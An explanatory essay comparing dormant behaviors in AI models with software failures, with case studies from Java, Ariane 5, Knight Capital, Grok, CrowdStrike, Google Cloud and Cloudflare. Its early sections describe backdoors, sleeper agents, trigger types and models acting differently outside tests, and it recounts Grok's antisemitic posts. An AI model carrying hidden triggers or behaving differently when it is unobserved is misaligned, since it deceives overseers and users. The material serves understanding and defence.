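# How dormant behaviors in deployed AI models are triggered by unexpected inputs, compared with software failures

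## What a dormant behavior is in a program and in a neural network

A dormant behavior, also called a latent behavior, is something a deployed computer system can do but does not do on ordinary inputs. The input, setting, state or timing that makes it appear is called the trigger. Conventional programs and neural networks (the systems behind today's AI models) both have dormant behaviors, but these arise in different ways and take different forms inside the system.

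The search routine in Java's standard library contained a bug for about nine years before it broke a user's program. Joshua Bloch, in *Extra, Extra* (2006), traced the crash to one line that fails only on lists of roughly a billion entries or more.

The Gaperon language models, trained mainly on English and French, normally continue an English text in English. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) added a fixed three-word phrase of mock Latin to the end of the text, and the models continued in French.

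A dormant behavior's activation event is the first time it runs in real use. The term is unrelated to a neural network's "activations", the numbers it computes between input and output. For the Java routine, the activation event came when somebody searched a long enough list. Triggering a behavior in a laboratory, even thousands of times, does not count as an activation event. A dormant behavior is not necessarily harmful. For example, the code that shuts down an overheating pump is dormant on most days, as intended.

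### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) divides what people commonly call a bug into faults, errors and failures. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant otherwise. The input that activates a dormant fault is called its "activation pattern".

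The Java routine shows all of this in one line. It finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. To find the middle it adds the lowest and highest positions still in play and divides by two:

mid = (low + high) / 2

Java stores each of these numbers in 32 bits, so the largest possible value is 2³¹ − 1, a little over two billion. A larger sum wraps around to a negative number, and halving it gives a negative value for mid. The routine then tries to read the entry at that negative position, and Java halts it. The fault is the unguarded addition, the error is the negative value of mid, and the failure is the crash.

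The activation pattern is a search that moves far enough into the upper part of a very long list. On the first step low is zero, so the sum always fits. If the item is in the lower half of the list, both positions stay below 2³⁰ after that, and the sum never overflows, however long the list. Somebody could therefore have tested the routine on a billion entries, looked up an early one, and concluded that it worked.

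This is how a fault can last for years without causing a failure. Jon Bentley had proved a version of the same code correct and tested it in the textbook *Programming Pearls*, where the flaw went unnoticed for about two decades. Bloch points out that lists of a billion entries were inconceivable when Bentley wrote but common at Google by 2006.

An active fault can produce a wrong value without causing a visible failure, because the program may overwrite the value before using it or never use it at all. A program with no recorded failures may therefore still contain faults. Avižienis and colleagues add that most of the faults left in large, complex software are "elusive," meaning they become active only under intricate combinations of internal state and outside requests, which occur rarely and are hard to reproduce.

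### How a program picks its path

A program is a list of instructions with forks in it. At each fork the computer tests a condition and follows one branch or the other, and a code path is one complete sequence of instructions that it can follow in this way. Take a small program that prices parcels:

```
read weight
if weight <= 30:
    price = 2 * weight
else:
    price = 2 * weight + surcharge
```

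Suppose nobody ever gave "surcharge" a value. The testers try parcels of 1, 12 and 30 kilograms and get the right price each time, because all three take the first branch. The first customer with a 31-kilogram parcel sends the program to its last line, where it stops because it has no number to add. If the program checked a flag (a stored value that switches a feature on or off) instead of the weight, an administrator could send every parcel down the broken branch by changing that one value.

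A programmer who suspects the last line can read it, run it alone or delete it. Testers can also find out that it never ran by measuring coverage, which is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that their tests executed.

However, a faulty line can run many times without failing. The faulty line in Java ran on almost every search for nine years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced work using an AI model to find flaws in widely used software, reports a 16-year-old vulnerability in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times. Dormant faults in code therefore take two forms. Some lie on a path that has never run, as in the parcel program, and others are in lines that run constantly but fail only for certain values, as in Java and FFmpeg. Neural networks are much closer to the second form.

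### How a language model produces an answer

A language model learns from data, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, and nobody writes instructions for turning a question into an answer. The model consists of layers of simple processing nodes called neurons. The strength of each connection between neurons is a number called a weight, and a large model has billions of weights.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, units that are often fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Every layer then transforms these lists. A mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can come to reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A second part, the feed-forward network, processes each token's list separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives its standard form:

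FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

Here x is the token's list of numbers, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. After the last layer, the model has a score for each possible next token. The software uses these scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and repeats the whole calculation for the next one.

The formula uses every weight in both tables for every token, with no "if" that runs one branch and skips another. ReLU is the closest thing to a branch, because a neuron contributes nothing when its input is negative. A neuron could in principle output zero on all ordinary text and a large number only on a rare phrase. But that condition would be spread over thousands of weights, not written in any line of code.

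Mixture-of-experts models, a common design, use only some of their parameters for each token. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) contrasts them with dense networks, which use all their parameters every time. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward network with a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a learned component called the router selects a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an older model of this type, has 47 billion parameters and uses about 13 billion per token. Attention and the router itself are always active, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes. An expert that the router seldom selects would be a little like the parcel program's last line, except that no programmer chose the condition that leads to it.

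The weights get their values in stages. In pre-training, the developer runs the model on a very large amount of text and adjusts the weights whenever its output is wrong. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the developer rewards the desirable ones and penalizes the others. Safety training uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make a model refuse or avoid harmful behavior.

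A behavior that training has put into the weights therefore has no separate location there. The French switch in Gaperon is a good test of this because researchers know exactly what triggers it. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), an earlier study of the same models, found that the trigger uses components the model already has for handling language and does not form an isolated circuit. Researchers can still intervene on the mechanism, since Antoun and colleagues found that setting certain internal features to zero suppresses the switch. They also warn that corrupting the whole bottleneck through which the signal passes can damage the model's normal abilities. This evidence comes from one model family and one harmless behavior, but it fits what one would expect from the arithmetic.

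Some AI products contain branches that an engineer could find. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attacks that alter a network's structure as well as its weights. A chatbot also includes filters, web access and other tools around its model, and these are largely ordinary software with code paths.

### Where dormant behaviors come from

Some dormant behaviors are left over from an earlier purpose. In software, they usually come from code that remains in a running system although nobody intends it to run. Such code ran again at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012. A language model can similarly retain abilities from pre-training that safety training suppresses but doesn't remove. The comparison is loose because nobody can yet list a model's abilities the way a programmer can list a program's functions.

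Other faults are newly added. Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as a form of development because every repair or upgrade can introduce faults, as the original work did. The Java fault was in this group on the day the routine entered the library. For a language model, the corresponding change is a new round of fine-tuning or a new set of standing instructions.

People also plant dormant behaviors deliberately. In software, these have names such as logic bomb and trapdoor. In a neural network, a planted behavior is called a backdoor, and its maker chooses the trigger. A language model that behaves well until the trigger appears is called a sleeper agent. NIST dates the first backdoor attack that tampered with training data to 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of a classifier's training images and changed their labels. The classifier learned to associate the patch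 with the wrong label. Planting a behavior need not be malicious. Gaperon's triggers, for example, were put there for researchers.

Finally, training can produce behavior that nobody wrote, wanted or knew about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that models now more often distinguish between test settings and real deployment. If a model also behaves differently in the two, the absence of signs of a test acts as a trigger that nobody chose. Ordinary software also has plenty of unintended behavior, but that behavior follows from instructions that someone can read.

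### What sets them off

The simplest trigger is a value in the input, such as the position of an item in a huge list or Gaperon's Latin phrase. A trigger can also require several conditions at once. *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, describes some that activate only when several trigger tokens are all present, so a user is far less likely to activate them by accident.

A setting can also trigger a dormant behavior, even when the user's request is ordinary. Software engineers call this a configuration fault, such as a wrong security or storage parameter. For language models, the equivalent is the system prompt, the standing text that an operator places before a conversation. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the trigger could be a single field of that text, such as a user location of Reykjavik, with every other field at a harmless value.

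Programs and models differ most in timing. A program can contain a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations overlap or happen in a particular order, and heavy load can trigger it by slowing one of them down. A model has no clock, so the date can affect it only as part of its input. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes earlier work on a tool-using model whose malicious behavior stays dormant until a specified time, but for the model that trigger is an input value. Any true race condition would be in the software around the model.

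Some dormant behaviors appear only after a system has built up state over time. Programs "age" as they don't release memory or as rounding errors accumulate, and may fail after weeks of running correctly. A language model's weights normally stay fixed between conversations, so state has to build up elsewhere, either in a long conversation or in the notes and files of an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* mentions a backdoor that records its exposures to the trigger and acts only after a delay.

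The remaining kind of trigger is meaning, which has almost no equivalent in conventional programs. The trigger may be a topic, however the user words it, or a writing style or sentence structure, which *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) calls implicit triggers. An investigator cannot find such a trigger by searching for a string of characters, because no particular string is needed.

### How far the comparison goes

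The central similarity between code and neural networks is that good behavior on tested inputs is little evidence of good behavior on a rare, untested one. Bloch wrote that certainty about a program would require testing all possible input values, which is seldom feasible. It is even less feasible for language models. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ different three-token sequences, and each could appear at many places in a conversation.

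The chain from fault to error to failure applies less well to neural networks because the error is hard to identify. In a program, a negative list position is clearly wrong. In a network, no specification defines what each number should be, so an investigator cannot identify an error until the output goes wrong. NIST also reports a theoretical result that, without further assumptions about the attack, backdoors are indistinguishable from features that occur naturally in the training data. A model that answers "Bonjour" in French has learned a regularity, and so has a model that answers three words of mock Latin in French. Whether either one is a backdoor depends on what someone intended, which cannot be read from the weights.

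A trigger in a network also often works only some of the time. Given the same input and internal state, the Java routine crashes every time. Gaperon's triggers succeed in up to 99% of cases, but a weaker trigger might work only one time in fifty, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

Programs and neural networks differ most in how they are repaired. Bloch's correction computes the midpoint as low + (high − low) / 2, and anyone can check that this removes the overflow. Developers usually try to fix a model by training it further, which changes many weights at once, and they have no comparable way to check that the behavior is gone. In the Sleeper Agents experiments of 2024, planted behaviors persisted after further training.

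## Old code that was left in place and ran again

Software teams often leave code they no longer need in place, because removing it takes work and could break something else. This is usually harmless. In the failures of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012 and the chatbot Grok in 2025, something left over from an earlier version ran under conditions that nobody had checked it for. The evidence is much better for Ariane and Knight than for Grok. Investigators recovered Ariane's computers and replayed its flight, and a regulator investigated Knight, but most of what is known about the cause of Grok's failure comes from the company that runs it.

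### Ariane 5, June 1996

The first Ariane 5 swerved off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The European and French space agencies appointed an inquiry board led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the loss to a routine that the rocket did not need.

Ariane 5's inertial reference system measured which way the rocket was pointing and how it was moving. The system was a unit with gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. It sent its measurements to the main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software. One was active, and the main computer would switch to the other if the first one failed.

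The units came almost unchanged from Ariane 4, and their software included an alignment routine. Before launch, this routine works out which way is down and which way is north, assuming the rocket is standing still. Its results are meaningless after liftoff, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight.

Earlier Ariane rockets kept the routine running in case controllers halted the countdown in its last few seconds. A fresh alignment would then take 45 minutes or more, and they could miss a short launch window. Letting the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode gave the ground equipment time to take back control. Controllers used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The board presumed that people thought it unwise to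 change something that worked well on Ariane 4.

The routine had therefore run repeatedly on Ariane 4 flights, but one number conversion inside it lay dormant. The routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't hold anything above 32,767. A larger value would raise an exception, a signal that the program could not carry out an instruction.

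The developers had analyzed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80% and reasoned that these three values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of the horizontal bias on Ariane 4, whose path in the first 40 seconds could not push the value past the limit. But nobody wrote the justification into the source code, and the board found no evidence that anyone had checked the unprotected variables against trajectory data.

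Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. At 36.7 seconds the value passed the limit in the backup unit, which shut itself down. The active unit did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The alignment routine would have stopped on its own about ten seconds after that. The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated it as flight data and swung the nozzles to full deflection to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and began to break up, which set off its self-destruct system.

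The board blamed the loss on both the conversion and the specification, which required a unit to shut down its processor after any exception. That rule makes sense for a random hardware fault, when the second unit is probably healthy, but not for a design fault that both units share. Here it shut down two working units. The board wrote that the computers could instead have kept sending their best estimates of the rocket's attitude.

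Ariane 5's planned flight path triggered the fault, and a test with that path would have exposed it. The supplier could have run such a test by feeding simulated accelerometer signals into a real unit on a turntable, but the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of the unit's specification.

Simulations of complete flights offered a second opportunity to find the fault. The project had first planned to include the real units, but decided in 1992 to replace them with software models. The engineers argued that the units were already fully qualified and that the test electronics could not produce signals precise enough for the navigation software. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but thought it risky to assume that earlier use on Ariane 4 had validated the units for a different rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the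 actual trajectory and reproduced the whole chain of events.

The board's first recommendation was to switch off the alignment routine at lift-off and, more generally, to run no software function in flight unless the flight needs it. The rules for unused code in aviation software are based on the same idea. The board also wanted engineers to assume that software was faulty until it was shown to be correct, which reversed the project's practice.

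### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The firm accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

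The code was part of SMARS, the program that sent Knight's orders out to the market. SMARS took in a "parent" order, such as a request to buy 1,000 shares, and sent out one or more "child" orders to the places where shares were available. A function called Power Peg had once handled some of this work. It counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the parent order was full. The SEC did not publish the code, but the logic it describes is roughly this:

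```
while filled < ordered:
    send a child order
    filled = filled + shares just traded
```

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers, where SMARS could still call it. In 2005 the firm wanted the counting step for another application and moved it to an earlier point in the program. In the sketch above, this is like moving the last line above the loop, so that the count never rises and the loop never ends. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the move, and nothing in daily use depended on it, so nobody noticed that it would no longer stop.

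In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange announced a new program for retail investors' orders, to start on 1 August. Knight wrote new SMARS code for the program and intended it to replace Power Peg. To mark orders for the program, the programmers reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. On any server that still had the old code, setting the flag to "yes" would still switch on Power Peg.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed. Installing in stages, which is normally a way to catch mistakes early, probably could not have caught this one. The exchange's program had not opened, so Knight would have had no reason to send orders with the flag, and without them the eighth server would have behaved like the other seven.

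The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, when a Knight system began sending automated e-mails about SMARS with the error "Power Peg disabled". The faulty installation caused these messages, which appeared as SMARS processed a separate batch of orders for pre-market trading. By the time the market opened at 9:30, a group of staff had received 97 of them. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

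When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent child orders without stopping. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume and the price moved by more than 10%.

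Knight had controls that might have limited the damage, but none of them could stop SMARS. One part of the firm's order system recorded that the customer orders had been filled but did not pass this on to SMARS. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block new orders. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen, which did not display the limits or raise alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

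The engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading, and one of their attempted repairs made things worse. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, a reasonable step because the trouble had started the day that code came into use. Going back to the previous version is a common remedy for a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault. Orders with the flag kept arriving, and they now activated Power Peg on those seven servers as well.

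The SEC named several checks that could have prevented the loss. A second technician could have found the missed server, and staff could have treated the e-mails as alerts or retested Power Peg in 2005. Each of these depends on a person looking in the right place. The SEC also noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. That comparison seems the most valuable check, because it would have shown that the router was buying far more shares than customers had asked for, whatever the cause, even if nobody remembered that Power Peg existed.

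Knight had also received a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and generated live price quotes from it. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. The firm fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

### Allspaw's objection to the Knight order

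John Allspaw, an engineer who works on the operation of large websites, thinks people should not read the SEC's order as an explanation of the accident. In Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, he argues that a proper post-mortem has to explain how an event happened as the people closest to the work understood it. The SEC's job was instead to compare Knight's conduct with the agency's rules. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty.

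Allspaw mainly objects to counterfactuals, statements that people "could have" or "failed to" do something. These describe events that did not happen and don't explain why the actual decisions made sense to the people who made them. He also warns that a huge loss makes every earlier decision look reckless, and asks whether readers would judge Knight's precautions the same way if it had lost $1,000. Electronic trading has no investigator separate from its regulator, as American aviation does, so nobody was in a position to write the report Allspaw wanted.

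He is right about the human side of the case. The 97 e-mails, for example, look damning in hindsight, but the order gives no figure for how many automated messages the same group received on a normal morning. If the group received thousands, ignoring these was unremarkable. The order also gives no reason why Knight kept Power Peg for nine years or why its programmers reused the flag instead of creating a new one. Engineers who want to prevent a similar failure would need to know both.

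The objection weakens the technical account much less, because that account does not depend on a judgment about what prudent people would have done. The moved counter, the flag's double meaning and the missed server together explain how 212 orders became millions of trades.

### Grok, July 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on the social network X when a user tags it in a post. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that xAI apologized at the end of that week and blamed "deprecated code", meaning code that people should no longer use.

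The leftover material in this case was mostly plain English. A chatbot's language model receives its system prompt (the standing instructions) and the user's message as one text, which ordinary software assembles. According to xAI's statement, quoted on the web page *Groks instructies*, an update to this software that went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unintentionally added a set of old instructions to the text. xAI said the change was independent of the underlying language model. The old instructions stayed in use for 16 hours.

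Several of the eleven instructions were harmless, such as one to reply in the language of the post. xAI said it found the responsible lines through "ablations", experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time and see what changes. It blamed three lines. One told Grok not to be "afraid to offend people who are politically correct", another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third asked for engaging, human-sounding replies. xAI said that under these instructions Grok adopted whatever views were already in a thread, including hateful ones.

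On this account, the trigger was the old instructions combined with a hostile thread. That would explain why many of Grok's replies during those hours could have been normal. The account fits less well with Engadget's observation that some replies contained Nazi references no user had asked for.

xAI's statement did not say when the company had last used the old instructions or how Grok had behaved with them. The Ariane and Knight records are strongest on this kind of history. The instructions may always have been risky. If they had once worked without trouble, something else must have changed since, either the model or the rest of its instructions, much as Knight had moved its counter while Power Peg was out of use.

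xAI said that it normally tests the language model first and then the complete bot, with its instructions and tools, before releasing a change. It did not say whether the update of 7 July went through those tests. Two months earlier, after Grok had begun to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, the company had promised that employees would no longer be able to change the bot's instructions without a review. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that episode. A review of that kind could easily miss the July change, which reached the instructions through other software. An automatic comparison between the approved instructions and the text that the model actually received would have shown eleven extra lines at once. This is the same kind of check as comparing the orders that enter and leave a router.

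People noticed the problem by reading the posts. xAI said its staff saw undesired responses on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate, and that it disabled the bot at 3:13 that afternoon. Grok therefore stayed online for at least three hours after staff first saw the responses. xAI then deleted the instructions, reran the posts and threads that had triggered the behavior, and added monitoring and further checks before release.

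### The model's part in the Grok failure

Musk's own remarks suggest a wider cause. He first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and later blamed a "system prompt regression", according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. On 12 July, in a post reproduced by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to fix things through the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He was complaining about how hard it is to steer Grok away from two political extremes at once, so the post is not quite a rival explanation of what happened on 8 July, but it does imply that the material for such replies was in the model's weights.

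The two accounts can both be true, because xAI described what changed on the night of 7 July and Musk described the model it affected. A line about not fearing to offend people contains no praise of Hitler, so the praise must have come from the model. Before xAI published its explanation, Solomon Messing of New York University told Engadget, in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'*, that a change in training was a more likely cause than a line in the system prompt. But he was discussing a different line, which xAI had publicly added a few days earlier, and he did not know about the eleven old instructions.

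Some evidence from outside the company supports xAI's account. *No, Grok, No*, a commentary published the day after the incident, noted reports that the private version of Grok was behaving normally while the public bot was not. This would be expected if the fault lay in the software around the public bot, but also if xAI had put a differently trained model on X. Futurism reported a claim of the second kind from an unnamed person who had worked closely with Grok's models. This person thought that the underlying model was probably fine but that the new version on X lacked some basic controls that developers usually add after pre-training.

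Other evidence suggests that the old instructions were not the only cause. Axios' *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (2025) reported that on 5 July, two days before the update, Grok had already written that Jewish people "dominate leadership" in Hollywood studios. Over the same holiday weekend, xAI had edited Grok's published instructions to tell it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The Verge Today confirms that these edits were separate from the instructions xAI later blamed. Most likely, Grok already tended to produce such material and the old instructions made it far worse.

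Outsiders can check only part of this. They can read many of the posts, although a screenshot may not show invisible instructions that a user added to a message. They can also track changes to the published instructions and measure their effects, as The New York Times did. The Decoder's summary, *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reports that by 11 July, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the test questions, but its answers on social topics such as abortion still leaned left. Instructions can evidently change a model's answers considerably without overriding everything it learned in training, which is consistent with what Musk found.

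Nobody outside xAI can inspect the update, repeat the ablations on the same model or find out whether the company had recently retrained it. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, without the safety report that leading developers usually publish, and Fortune (2025) noted that the company had given no details of its internal evaluations. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), published that December, cites Grok's public presence on X as an example of evaluating a model in real-world use, which would include the exchanges on 8 July in which users provoked the bot.

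Some problems continued after xAI deleted the instructions. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, which it does not have, it searched the web and found the jokes about "MechaHitler". The programmer Simon Willison quoted xAI's explanation, in which the company also said it had changed the instructions again to fix the problem.

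## New code that met its first triggering input after release

New code can also contain dormant behaviors. A feature can pass its tests, reach every machine and run for weeks before it receives a value it can't handle. This happened to the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 and to Google Cloud in 2025, and Cloudflare had two similar outages late that year. At Amazon Web Services in 2025 and at an Ohio electricity company in 2003, the trigger was a coincidence of timing. A government task force investigated the Ohio case. Nearly all the evidence on the others comes from the companies themselves, whose reports cover the mechanisms in detail but the decisions behind them much less.

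### CrowdStrike, July 2024

On 19 July 2024 an update from CrowdStrike crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to The Stack's *Fuzzing and staggering*. CrowdStrike's sensor, a program installed on each computer to watch for attacks, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. When an ordinary program reads from an invalid memory address, usually only that program crashes, but a kernel driver that does so crashes all of Windows.

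The company updated the sensor in two ways. It released new code in stages, first to its own machines, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent out detection rules as data files, without stages, so they could counter new kinds of attack quickly.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a counting mistake in version 7.11 of the sensor. This version introduced rules about named pipes, which are channels that Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file listed 21 fields that such a rule could test, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to test them against. In outline, the sensor applied a rule like this:

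```
for i from 1 to 21:
    if rule[i] is not a wildcard:
        compare rule[i] with value[i]
```

A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor doesn't need to read the value. The absence of value 21 had no effect as long as field 21 contained a wildcard.

The developers ran 12 automated test cases on the new feature, using data they chose by hand, with a wildcard in field 21 every time. On 5 March the company also ran a stress test to check for slowdowns and other side effects on a range of operating systems. This test used a rule designed to match any possible value, so field 21 was even less likely to contain a specific criterion. The same function fetches the value for every field, so a coverage report would probably have shown that function as tested.

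The next safeguard was the Content Validator, a program that checks rule files before release. It compared each file with the definitions, and both the definitions and the July rules had 21 fields. It did not check whether the sensor's code supplied that many, so it missed the original mistake.

CrowdStrike had also released four rules of this type, one on 5 March and three in April, and all four worked. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists these successes, the March stress test and trust in the validator as reasons for releasing the July rules. But all four earlier rules had a wildcard in field 21, so their four and a half months of service were good evidence only about rules with a wildcard there. Microsoft's certification program for Windows drivers had a similar limit, because CrowdStrike ran the required tests with whatever rule files were current at the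 time.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific criterion in field 21. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, the sensor looked up the 21st entry in a list of 20 and treated whatever came next in memory as an address. The value passed the code's check for an empty address, but it was not a valid one, and Windows crashed when the sensor tried to read from it.

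CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected only the computers that had not yet received it. By 29 July about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again.

Counting the inputs when building the sensor would have prevented the crash, and so would checking the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike had written both of these small checks by 25 July. The company correctly stresses that the faulty file was configuration data and not code, but the data determined which values the code tried to read.

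### Google Cloud, June 2025

CrowdStrike's faulty code had run many times with other values, but the code that failed at Google had apparently never run in real use. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a status page from a Google customer, reproduces Google's full incident report.

Requests to Google's cloud services pass through a program called Service Control, which checks that the customer has permission and has not exceeded a quota. Each region has its own copy of the program and its own database of policies. On 29 May 2025 Google added a new kind of quota check and released the code region by region. The new code would run only when somebody added a policy that used it, and nobody did during the release.

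At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a policy change with unintended blank fields entered the database. Google copies such policies around the world within seconds because quotas apply globally. In every region, Service Control read the policy, ran the new code for the first time and followed a reference to data that wasn't there. The code had no error handling for this, so the program crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

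Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes. The developers had included a "red button" to switch off the new check, and the engineers had used it everywhere within 40 minutes of the start of the outage. Most regions then began to recover, but the largest ones took longer. When the copies of Service Control in Iowa restarted, they all queried the same database at once and overloaded it. The software should have waited a random and increasing time before each retry, but nobody had built this in. Recovery in Iowa took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

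The outage also disabled some of the systems used to detect and report it. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because its status system depended on the services that had failed. Some customers who ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud lost it too. An earlier notice from Google, preserved in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), lists dozens of affected products, including Gmail and Google Meet.

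Google's report says that a feature flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. With a flag, engineers could have turned on the new check for internal projects first and then for one region at a time. But this would have revealed the fault only if those projects had a policy that used the check and contained blank fields. The flag would certainly have limited the damage if the bad policy had arrived while the check was still off in most regions. If Google had finished turning it on by 12 June without trying such a policy, the outage would have been just as wide. Knight Capital's staged installation had also finished before its trigger could arrive.

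### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare runs a network that filters and speeds up traffic between websites and their visitors. On 18 November 2025, many of the sites that use it showed error pages for about three hours. The company's chief executive traced the outage that same day to a change in database permissions (Prince, 2025, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*).

One of Cloudflare's products uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a bot, based on a list of traits called features. A database query generates this list every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network to respond quickly to new kinds of bot.

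The query looked up a table's columns by the table's name but did not specify a database. This had worked because only one database was visible. At 11:05 UTC engineers deployed a change that made a second database visible, and that database contained underlying tables of the same name. The query now returned duplicates, and the list more than doubled in length.

The software that read the list had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in use. The new list had more than 200. Prince states this clearly but does not fully explain the numbers, since twice 60 is only 120.

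Cloudflare was moving its customers from an old version of its proxy (the program that handles each request) to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new proxy detected that the list was too long and produced an error. Its programmers had written the next step as if an error could not occur there, so the program stopped and visitors saw an error page. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. As a result, websites that used the scores to block bots turned away real visitors. Other websites on the old proxy were unaffected.

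The old proxy did less damage that day, and engineers moved two internal services back to an earlier version while still looking for the cause. But its failure alone would have been harder to detect, because monitoring that counts error pages would have recorded nothing unusual. Language models usually fail like the old proxy, giving a wrong answer without an error message.

The engineers took about two hours to become confident that the feature file was to blame. They were updating the database one part at a time, and the query that built the file ran every five minutes. It produced a bad file when it ran on a part with the new permissions and a good one otherwise. The network therefore failed, recovered and failed again, which suggested an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence at about the same time, making an attack seem more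 likely. At 14:30 engineers sent out an older version of the file, and most traffic returned to normal.

### Cloudflare, December 2025

Cloudflare had another outage on 5 December that lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic, according to Cloudflare (2025). This time the faulty code was many years old, but engineers had never before used it in the way that made it fail.

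The engineers were trying to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. This meant inspecting larger requests, so they began a gradual rollout that raised a memory limit from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool at the time, and it had no effect on customers, so the engineers turned it off through a separate system that sends settings to every server within seconds.

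The tool was part of Cloudflare's firewall, which applies a list of rules to each request. Most rules do something simple, such as blocking or logging the request, but a rule with the action "execute" runs another list of rules. The testing tool used a rule of this type. To turn it off, engineers used a kill switch that makes the proxy skip a rule. They had used the switch several times before and followed the standard procedure, but had never applied it to an "execute" rule. Simplified, the code did this:

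```
if rule is not switched off:
    apply rule    # an "execute" rule creates a record here

if rule.action == "execute":
    look up the results in that record
```

The kill switch worked as intended, and the proxy skipped the rule. The last step checked only the rule's type, not whether the proxy had applied it, so it tried to use a record that did not exist and the request failed. The fault affected only customers who used the old proxy and a standard set of Cloudflare's rules.

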